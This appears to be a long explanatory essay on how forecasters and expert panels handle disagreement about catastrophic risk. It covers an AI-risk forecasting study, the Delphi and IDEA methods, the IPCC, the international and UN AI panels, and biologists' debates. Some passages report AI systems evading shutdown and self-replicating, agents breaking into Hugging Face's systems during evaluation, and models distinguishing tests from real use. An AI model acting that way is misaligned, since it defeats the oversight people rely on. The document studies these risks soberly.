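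The template would suit instrumental convergence, one of the central arguments about AI risk. According to this argument, almost any goal gives a capable AI system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A sceptic who had spent some months defending it to other sceptics would probably find better objections to it. This would clarify the argument, but the participants would still need another way to estimate a probability from it.

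### The 2023 study

The Forecasting Research Institute tried another substitute for experiments. In April and May 2023, it asked opponents to forecast how future events would change their minds about AI. The main account is the institute's own report, by Rosenberg and colleagues. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the study in December 2025.

The institute recruited eleven sceptics from the 2022 tournament. All had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and they had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. A few people started with less extreme estimates, including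 one sceptic at 3% and one member of the concerned group at 4%.

The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants wrote on the study's online forum, and each had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks. On each call, the two summarised each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes. The organisers moderated about 35 of the calls.

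Before the study began, the sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then of Open Philanthropy, on why this century may be the most important in history, along with other material on AI risk. They could also question experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The concerned group had no comparable preparation on the case for scepticism. This imbalance was a reasonable response to critics of the tournament who thought that superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for concern, but it makes the study a weaker test of the opposite suspicion, that AI safety researchers spend too little time with thoughtful doubters.

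The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of the most promising into precise questions, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of these. Four questions also got a more careful treatment of about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if that event happened.

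### How far the forecasts moved

Nearly all the change was in the concerned group, whose median forecast of existential catastrophe dropped by five points, to 20%. The sceptics' median rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who had made a typing error at the start.

No member of the concerned group raised a forecast. Three lowered theirs because of the political response to AI that spring. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because leading figures in the field had signed a public statement about the danger. That person might have made the same change just from reading the news. The study had no comparison group of people who forecast without arguing, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the collaboration.

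The two groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places. When the organisers asked for the probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

### Four explanations

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four reasons why the groups might disagree. The groups might not have understood each other's arguments. They might expect different things to happen by 2030, or they might disagree only about the longer term. Or they might see the world differently in ways that go well beyond AI.

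The study provides good evidence that misunderstanding was not the main reason for the disagreement. At the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and each group's list for its opponents closely matched the opponents' own list. For example, both groups named the difficulty of killing everyone as a leading argument for low risk. The report calls this evidence moderate in its summary and strong in its conclusion, and moderate seems more accurate. The organisers themselves judged how well the lists matched, whereas a stricter test would ask outsiders to guess which side had written each list. Some participants also said that their opponents misunderstood them, and people can recite an argument without understanding why anyone finds it convincing.

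There is also substantial evidence for long-term differences. A participant suggested asking about a wider range of bad outcomes over a thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the world's population and a collapse in human well-being. The table gives the median chance that AI causes at least one of these outcomes.

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
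| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The rows don't add up exactly because they are medians of separate questions. Over the whole period the groups nearly agree, but the concerned group expects the danger soon and the sceptics expect most of it after 2100. Both groups thought it very likely (88% and 90%) that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected some important jobs to keep needing people, and thought that machines would take much longer to master the physical world. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but that people would not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

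The longer period explains only part of this agreement. The first row still stops at 2100, yet the concerned group's figure there is only about five times the sceptics', compared with more than 150 times for existential catastrophe. Much of that drop comes from the wider definition of a bad outcome. The agreement may still matter for policy. One sceptic thought that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance.

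The evidence that the two groups had different outlooks comes mostly from the researchers' interpretation of the discussions. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. A typical sceptic thought that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, multiplied their probabilities and got a small chance of extinction. A typical member of the concerned group thought that many separate things would have to go right for humanity to survive, and the same method gave a small chance of survival. Both calculations are arithmetically sound, but choosing between them depends on what one expects to happen if nobody does anything special, which the arithmetic cannot establish.

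This explanation is compatible with the one about long-term expectations. Someone who thinks the world usually changes slowly will naturally expect AI to take centuries to displace humans. The difference in outlook may well cause the difference in forecasts, but the study can't establish that because it covered only one topic.

That leaves the idea that the two groups expected different things by 2030. To test it, the researchers needed a way to measure how much the answer to a question would change people's minds.

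### Value of information

Value of information (VOI) measures how much the answer to a question would change one person's belief, in expectation. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at p. She gives a crux probability c, and would move to p₁ if the answer were yes and to p₀ if it were no. Then

VOI = c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p),

where D is the size of the move from the old forecast to the new one. The study measures it on a logarithmic scale:

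D(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y)), with logarithms to base 10.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will show an ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The value of information (VOI) of this crux is 0.0045. Learning whether AI actually causes a catastrophe, which is the most she could learn, would be worth 0.217, so the crux provides about 2% of the maximum. Even so, it is comparable to the concerned group's better cruxes.

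Participants differed a lot in which questions they found informative, and they seldom agreed on the best one. For the typical participant, the best question on the list provided between 5% and 10% of the possible information. Some questions on popular topics would not change the forecast of the median person in each group at all, such as whether the American economy had grown by 4% a year until 2030, or whether the US government had made companies test AI systems before deployment.

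The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say they had halved their estimates of the risk. That result would not change the median sceptic's estimate at all. If someone whose judgement you trust changes their mind, they have probably seen good evidence, and the study's researchers favour this explanation over the less charitable one of tribal loyalty. Relying on trusted people still makes agreement harder, because each group trusts different people to recognise good evidence.

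Apart from whether their peers would change their minds, the sceptics most wanted to know about new lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. The concerned group was more interested in whether researchers would find ways to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Research that resolved one group's main uncertainties could easily leave the other group's views unchanged.

### Value of discrimination

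An organiser who wants to bring two people's views closer together needs to know how answering a question would affect their disagreement. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures this effect as their current disagreement minus their expected disagreement once they know the answer. The answer should narrow their disagreement if VOD is positive and widen it if VOD is negative.

It is easiest to see how this works if the gap is simply the difference between two forecasts in percentage points. On that measure, no crux can be expected to shrink the gap if both people think it equally likely. Suppose both give it probability c, and the gap will be g₁ if the answer is yes and g₀ if it is no. Count a gap as negative if the two people would swap places, so that the calmer one becomes the more worried. Each person's forecast today is the average of their two possible future forecasts, weighted by c.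 Today's gap is therefore

c × g₁ + (1 − c) × g₀.

The expected size of the gap after the answer arrives is

c × |g₁| + (1 − c) × |g₀|,

which can't be smaller, because removing minus signs never reduces a sum. If one person stays the more worried whatever happens, the expected gap is exactly the same as today's. If they might swap places, it is larger.

People must therefore disagree about how likely the crux is. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, person A gives the crux a 50% chance and person B gives it 10%.

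| | A's risk forecast | B's risk forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| If the answer is yes | 40% | 5.5% | 34.5 points |
| If the answer is no | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 points |

An observer who gives the crux a 30% chance of a yes expects a gap of 0.3 × 34.5 + 0.7 × 9.5 = 17 points, seven fewer than today. The gap shrinks on average because each person expects the other to be surprised. A thinks the answer could easily be yes, which would make B more worried, and B is fairly sure it will be no, which would make A much calmer. Neither expects their own forecast to change on average. A good crux for two opponents is a question on which their predictions clearly differ and whose answer both will accept.

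The study used a somewhat different measure. It took the disagreement between forecasts p and q to be

(p − q) × (log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q))),

which is the sum of what each person would gain, under a logarithmic scoring rule, by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. The rule about equally likely cruxes holds for this measure too. The researchers also had no neutral observer, so they combined the two people's probabilities for the crux by taking the geometric mean of their odds. For A and B, whose odds are 1 and 1/9, that gives odds of 1/3, or a 25% chance.

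### The best shared crux

The strongest shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, or a similar evaluator will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best systems can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation when operating "in the wild". The median member of the concerned group gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents, counting both the quick and the careful version of the question. The next best question was the best crux for only seven pairs.

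Rosenberg and colleagues work through the calculation for the middle-ranked pair, whom they call Yael and Blake. Yael put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and Blake at 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 points. If an evaluator finds the capabilities, Yael will rise to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If no evaluator does, Yael will drop to 19.4% and the gap will narrow to about 19. Yael gave a 31.5% chance that an evaluator would find them and Blake gave 15%, which combine to about 22%. On the study's logarithmic measure, the expected disagreement falls by 5.35%. The report converts this to a new gap of 21.48 points, though weighting the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7. By either method, the best question that 22 people could find in two months would narrow the gap by about one point on average.

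Most of the expected agreement comes from the possibility that 2030 passes without a positive finding, in which case the concerned group will become slightly less worried. A positive finding would raise the sceptics' median estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they think it so unlikely that it adds little to the expected agreement. It would even reassure some of the concerned group, since it would show that evaluators can catch dangerous systems in time.

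The question could resolve positively at any time, but it can't resolve negatively until the end of 2030. Its wording may cause a dispute before then. An AI system could be said to avoid deactivation if it rents computers from several companies and restarts itself whenever one of them shuts it down. So could a system that breaks into well-guarded computing centres and hides there, which is much harder. If evaluators report the first kind of ability, the concerned group may say that the question has resolved, and the sceptics may say that this isn't what they meant. Under Kahneman's rules, an arbiter would write down each side's interpretation in advance to prevent this.

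Other questions would probably push the groups further apart. One was whether five AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. A participant called Riley, who put the risk at 30%, would go down to 15% if they did and up to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put it at one in a billion, would ignore the result. Both thought the researchers would probably not halve their estimates, so Riley's estimate would most likely rise and Claire's would stay the same.

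### Why the cruxes were weak

Part of the reason is that anyone who starts with a very low estimate has to consider a large increase unlikely. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it above 1%, since a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Seven years is also a short time to learn about a danger that the sceptics mostly place after 2100. And there may be better questions that nobody thought of.

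The forecasts themselves may also be unreliable, because nobody knows how well people can predict their own changes of mind. Members of the concerned group often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but three of them later lowered theirs because of the political reaction to AI. When asked how likely catastrophe would be if two AI incidents killed large and growing numbers of people by 2030, the group gave a median forecast of 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour's. With more thought, the group went from treating the incidents as a bad sign to treating them as a good one. With only 22 participants, chance could easily have changed the ranking of most questions.

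Participants also forecast the effect of each event on its own, so the study has no data on combinations. If evaluators found dangerous capabilities and an AI system had also begun to write and release better AI software without permission, a sceptic might become far more worried than either event alone would make her.

A conditional tree can record them. It starts with one question and then branches, so that the forecaster answers each later question separately for every earlier outcome. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that evaluators will find dangerous capabilities by 2030. If they do, she sees a 50% chance that governments will impose strict controls by 2035, and otherwise only a 10% chance. With dangerous capabilities she puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% under strict controls and 30% without them. If evaluators find nothing, her figures are 2% and 4%. Her overall risk is then

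0.2 × (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30%) + 0.8 × (0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 4%) = 7.04%.

Two opponents who fill in the same tree can see exactly where they disagree. They may agree about every risk at the ends of the branches and differ only about whether governments will act, in which case they should be debating politics rather than AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute builds such trees from AI experts' forecasts in a separate project, and the 2023 study considered some of the cruxes those experts proposed. However, a tree with ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 combinations of answers, far more than anyone can think about carefully, so the builders have to leave out most of the questions that somebody considers important.

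## How do expert panels handle members who disagree?

The 2023 study of AI risk ended with 22 separate forecasts. Researchers can use those, but a minister who consults an expert panel usually wants one assessment to act on. Someone then has to decide how to handle the members who don't accept it.

### Delphi: arguing by questionnaire

In the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American military think tank, asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The experts answered a series of questionnaires without meeting to discuss them. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, but by the end the highest estimate was about twice the lowest.

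The Delphi method is one way for expert panels to handle disagreement. In the first round, each expert answers alone. The organiser then sends everyone the median, the range that covers the middle half of the answers, and people's reasons, all without names. In the second round, everyone may revise their answers, and those who stay outside the middle half explain why. The organiser circulates the explanations and repeats the process until the answers stop changing, usually after two to four rounds. The last median is the panel's answer.

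Anonymity stops junior members from deferring to famous ones, and it lets people change their minds without losing face. It also means nobody has to answer publicly for a careless estimate.

In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found 16 studies that compared Delphi with a plain average of separate estimates. Delphi was more accurate in 12 and less accurate in two. It was also more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five of eight studies and less accurate in one. Many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so the results may not carry over to specialists. The method seems to work when the people who know least change their estimates most, because this moves the median towards the estimates of those who know more.

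People may also change their answers simply because they think others disagree with them. Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant showed this in a 1971 Delphi study of goals for a school of education. They falsely told participants that the group had rated an unpopular goal highly, and its rating then rose well above average. The narrowing of the RAND estimates is therefore weak evidence that the final numbers were right.

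### IDEA: discussion without a duty to agree

Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and colleagues developed the IDEA protocol, in which experts talk to each other but don't have to agree. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

Suppose a panel has to estimate the chance that a laboratory will have a leak in the next ten years.

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the evidence alone and gives a lowest plausible figure, a highest plausible figure and a best guess, in that order. Starting with the extremes makes people think of reasons on both sides before they settle on a number. If the question is about a quantity, such as the number of people infected, they also state how sure they are that the truth lies inside their range.
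2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows everyone's figures under code names and asks what could explain the highest and lowest. One expert may have said 30% because she counted accidents that infect a single worker, while the others said 2% because they counted only outbreaks.
3. **Estimate.** Everyone answers again in private.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator averages the second answers, sometimes giving more weight to people who did well on test questions.

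Victoria Hemming, Burgman and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 with 76 people, who predicted 14 future events and measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. The group averages almost always beat the individuals. Answers improved after discussion, though some of that improvement could have come from having a second try. The 2022 forecasting tournament used a similar sequence with reciprocal scoring added, and its medians also beat the typical member.

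### How the climate panel agrees on its words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988, assesses research that others have published. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments selects from the nominees. The authors draft chapters, send them out for review and respond to every comment. Government delegates then meet for about a week and approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The authors attend and can resist any change that contradicts their chapters.

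The IPCC's rules require authors to describe differing scientific views where appropriate. If governments can't reach consensus on a report, a government can have its objection recorded, but individual authors have no right to attach a signed dissent.

Authors use two scales to express uncertainty. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on how good the evidence is and how consistent it is. The likelihood scale attaches words to probabilities. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. An author can therefore report that an outcome seems improbable but that the evidence for this is poor.

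Readers don't always interpret the IPCC's probability phrases as intended. When David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to put numbers on them, the answers were generally closer to 50% than the official meanings. Printing the numbers beside the phrases helped. The scale is also too coarse for existential threats. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought AI was nearly a hundred times as likely as natural causes to wipe out humanity by 2100, but both risks would count as "exceptionally unlikely".

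Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that seeking agreement leads expert panels to downplay extreme outcomes. Their main example was the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out the possibility that ice sheets would flow much faster, because the panel had no accepted way to model it. Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted the panel to give more prominence to such possibilities and to minority views.

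The IPCC's 2007 summary mentioned the omission and warned that larger rises were possible, so the IPCC didn't hide the problem, but people who plan sea walls tend to remember the range. In 2021 the IPCC did better. For very high emissions, it gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 and added, with low confidence, that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching two metres.

Luke Kemp and colleagues complained more broadly in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers neglect catastrophic climate change, and called for an IPCC special report on it. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie replied that climate researchers already rely too much on implausibly high emissions scenarios. Both complaints could be right, since researchers can study unlikely emissions too much and still neglect how worse-than-expected warming would affect society.

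Consensus also has a political advantage, because a government that has approved every line of a summary can't easily dismiss it later. The drawback is that governments can remove things they dislike. In 2014 they cut figures showing emissions by countries' income group from one summary, though the material stayed in the longer report.

### The International AI Safety Report

After a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair an international review of research on advanced AI. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair picks the writers and senior advisers and has the final say on wording. Countries nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts, but governments don't approve the report line by line.

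The chair must seek consensus among these advisers. Any who still object to the near-final version can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. The rules don't give the writers that option, so a government's nominee has a clearer right to dissent than a scientist who drafted the chapter. But the writers must explain where and why experts in general disagree.

Bengio's team produced the January 2025 edition under these principles, according to the UK government (2025). For the February 2026 edition, the advisory panel had members from 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update published between the two editions, describes the panel's role as technical feedback only. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the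 chair or any individual contributor.

The 2025 summary defined loss of control, its most disputed risk, as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It reported broad agreement that existing systems couldn't cause this, then described three opinions about the next several years. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it had a modest probability but deserved attention because it would be so severe.

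This is better than a single vague phrase such as "a possible concern", because it separates what experts agree on from what they don't. But the passage omits how many experts hold each opinion. "Implausible" could mean 3% or one in a million, and "the next several years" has no end date, so nobody can score the three camps' predictions later. An expert who thinks loss of control is implausible and one who gives it a modest probability might even have the same number in mind. Publishing anonymous probability estimates for a question with a specific end date could have fixed much of this.

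In the 2026 edition they still judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but reported improvement in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. They also warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Readers of both editions can see how the agreed part changed, but not whether the experts who disagreed moved closer together.

### The United Nations' scientific panel

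The UN has since created a more permanent body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), it has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General recommends candidates for their expertise and to balance disciplines, regions and genders, but the criteria don't require a balance of opinion about how dangerous AI is.

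More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, and they elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. An American official objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, the Inquirer reported. Secretary-General António Guterres said three UN bodies had independently reviewed the candidates.

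The General Assembly set no procedure for the UN's scientific panel on AI to approve a text or record dissent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed notes of dissenting opinion, and a two-thirds vote of an advisory council when consensus failed, but the final terms included neither. According to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, governments also wanted to limit UN staff to administrative support and keep them from steering the panel's working methods. The members are therefore left to settle their own disputes.

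The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July, after three months of work that included a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. In a disclaimer, the panel describes the content as a broad consensus and doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". Ressa told reporters that the panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

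Such a rule favors statements that people can accept for different reasons. For example, the panel wrote that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents (systems that pursue goals with little supervision) will follow instructions. People who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% or at 50% could all sign that. The panel was more informative about economics, explaining that forecasts differ because researchers make different assumptions about how fast businesses will adopt AI and what new work it will create. The panel's examples of questions that science can't yet answer confidently don't include the chance of losing control of AI.

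In September the panel published its first thematic brief, on an incident that summer in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. The panel found that stopping this incident didn't guarantee that people could control more capable agents. It didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also avoided the common mistake of treating uncertainty as evidence of safety.

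Members differed somewhat in emphasis when they spoke for themselves. At an event on the day the brief was released, Joëlle Barral, a panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Bengio said that experts still disagree about what they can plausibly extrapolate from the evidence. Governments might have learned more from a signed note by each of them on that point than from another agreed paragraph.

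Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report leaves unclear how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence. Published dissents would also help with this by letting outsiders check whether members' positions follow their employers' interests. The panel still has time to adopt a rule on dissents, since its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

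### Belief and plausibility

All these panels struggle to convey how much of an estimate rests on evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes describing a risk with two numbers, belief and plausibility, alongside or instead of a single probability. Belief is the strength of the evidence that the event will happen, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

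Suppose a die has three hidden sides and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. Plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides might have stars too. Someone who judges by the visible sides alone would put the probability at 1/3.

To apply this to a catastrophe, an expert divides her confidence into three shares that add up to one: C for catastrophe, N for no catastrophe and I for ignorance. Then

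belief = C, plausibility = C + I, probability = C/(C + N).

In the table, three experts all give a probability of 10%.

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 10% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Eli | 1% | 9% | 90% | 1% | 91% |
| Fay | 0.1% | 0.9% | 99% | 0.1% | 99.1% |

Two experts, Dina and Fay, might each estimate a 10% risk. If Dina studies a natural hazard with a long record, more research would hardly change her estimate, so a government can go straight to deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Fay knows almost nothing about her threat, and one good study could change her estimate a lot. A government that heard only "10%" from each of them wouldn't know that Fay's estimate is much more likely to change.

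However, Fay's 10% depends on the formula, which uses only the 1% of her confidence that rests on evidence. A well-known alternative from Philippe Smets also counts ignorance, splitting it evenly between the two outcomes. It would leave Dina at 10% but put Fay at 0.1% + 49.5% = 49.6%. So an analyst can't infer the evidence behind a stated probability without asking how the expert dealt with what she didn't know.

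Lohn shows that the two sides in the 2023 study could in theory have had the same belief in catastrophe, even though their starting probabilities were 0.1% and 25%. A sceptic who assigns 0.05% to catastrophe, 49.95% to no catastrophe and 50% to not knowing gets the lower number, and a worried participant who assigns 0.05%, 0.15% and 99.8% gets the higher one. They would disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much they didn't know. Lohn doubts that this happened, because the worried participants gave positive reasons to expect disaster, but nobody asked the questions that would settle it.

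Combining several experts' estimates raises further problems. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's confidence represents ignorance, the standard rule gives a combined belief of 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. If the rest represents evidence against catastrophe, it gives 4.2%. In the second case, a rival rule that treats conflict between experts as ignorance gives 3%. Lohn admits that the methods can produce strange results, and that experts may be no better at estimating these quantities than at estimating probabilities.

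Plausibility is also a poor guide to priorities, since any unstudied threat, even a silly one, will score close to 100%. Lohn's practical advice avoids most of these difficulties. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, then ask how strong the evidence is for and against the event, which a panel could start doing at its next meeting.

### Agreed texts, ranges and signed dissents

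Suppose nine members of a panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, and the tenth puts it at 20% because she knows of a failure that the others think unlikely. The table shows three ways to report this.

| Method | What readers see | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| One agreed text | "The risk is low but deserves attention" | That anyone said 20%, and why |
| A range | 1% to 20% | That nine of the ten said 1% |
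| A signed minority statement | An estimate of 1%, and a page by the tenth member defending 20% | How little support she has, unless the panel adds a count |

A panel that combines its forecasts into one figure still has to choose how much weight to give a member who disagrees. The mean of the ten forecasts is 2.9%, nearly three times what most members believe, while the median is 1% and doesn't reflect the tenth member's forecast. If the panel reports the range, readers may assume the true figure lies within it, although all ten forecasts could be too high or too low.

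Of the three, only a signed statement requires the dissenter to give reasons. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote one as a member of the commission that investigated the 1986 break-up of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and the commission's report included it as a personal appendix on the shuttle's reliability. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. Reporting only the range would have made the two figures look equally credible. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and lose only one. Two of the programme's 135 flights ended in disaster.

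Feynman was famous enough that his threat to take his name off the report carried weight when he wanted his appendix included. Less powerful dissenters need a rule that protects them. Minority statements can also mislead readers, as Koehler's experiment with comments from two sides suggests, and companies or governments with a stake in the outcome will quote whichever statement suits them. On dangerous biology, a dissenter's best reason may be unsafe to publish.

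A panel can limit these problems by printing the number of members on each side and a short reply from the majority next to the dissent. It should also collect every member's estimate before the group discusses the question and publish the estimates without names, so that the views of members who disagree quietly are included. An agreed text is still best for conclusions that nearly everyone accepts, such as a finding that a particular AI system has broken its instructions.

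## How have biologists debated research that could cause a catastrophe?

Biologists have sometimes had to debate dangers that their own experiments would create, whereas most expert panels assess dangers that exist whatever the panel decides. In 1975, biologists reached an agreement on recombinant DNA in four days. They have disagreed since 2011 about making viruses more dangerous. Since 2024, many have come to oppose creating mirror life, a kind of organism that doesn't exist yet.

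### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species, and to copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments until they could discuss the dangers at an international meeting.

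About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California the following February. Most were biologists, but some were lawyers, physicians and journalists. The organisers drafted a provisional statement, and the participants voted on it on the last day. A few eminent biologists, including James Watson, thought the restrictions unnecessary.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) based its rules on the principle that containment should be as strict as the estimated risk requires, and it set out four levels of containment.

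| Risk | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the danger accurately and expect very little | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | The new organism is unlikely to cause worse disease or upset an ecosystem | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | The new organism might well cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, low air pressure inside the laboratory, bacteria that grow poorly outside it |
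| High | The damage could be severe | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, bacteria that can grow only in the laboratory |

The participants also agreed to put off some experiments altogether, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins.

The conference's best technical idea was to grow recombinant DNA in bacteria that can't survive in nature. Berg and colleagues thought this could make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. They also called the risk levels provisional and recommended reassessing them every year. This made it easier for people with different estimates to agree, because anyone who thought the danger was small could expect the rules to loosen. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines modelled on the statement and relaxed them within a few years.

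The Asilomar organisers limited the agenda to safety. They left out biological warfare and the genetic modification of human beings, which excluded most questions about what the new technique was for. In *Reconsidering Asilomar*, Russo calls the participants "an elite group". Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists had made public policy in private.

The narrow agenda probably made it possible to agree in four days. But people who discuss only how to contain an experiment have already assumed that it is worth doing, and the public, who would bear some of the risk, had no vote on whether it was. The conference also lacked some relevant experts. Berg and colleagues admitted that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive in the wild, and that molecular biologists don't usually study it. More ecologists and infection specialists might have improved the risk estimates.

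No known disaster has come from recombinant DNA. That may be because the rules worked or because the danger was always small, and the record can't show which.

### Making viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of it is harmless, but biologists disagree about experiments that make pathogens spread more easily or cause worse disease. The dispute began in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets. H5N1 has killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from one person to another. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, researchers voluntarily stopped work on the virus for about a year and resumed shortly before the US government issued new rules in 2013.

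In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had accidents with anthrax and bird flu, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox. Eighteen scientists and other experts formed the Cambridge Working Group (2014), which pointed out that incidents with regulated pathogens happened more than twice a week in the United States. The group wanted to halt the creation of new pathogens that might cause a pandemic until there was an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. It suggested a modern version of Asilomar as a starting point.

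A rival group, Scientists for Science, formed within weeks, and its founders included Fouchier and Kawaoka. They argued that laboratories could do such work safely under existing rules, and that nobody can predict which experiments will be useful. Supporters of the bird flu work said it showed health officials which mutations to look for in wild viruses. Critics replied that officials could seldom act on this information, and that safer experiments could answer many of the same questions.

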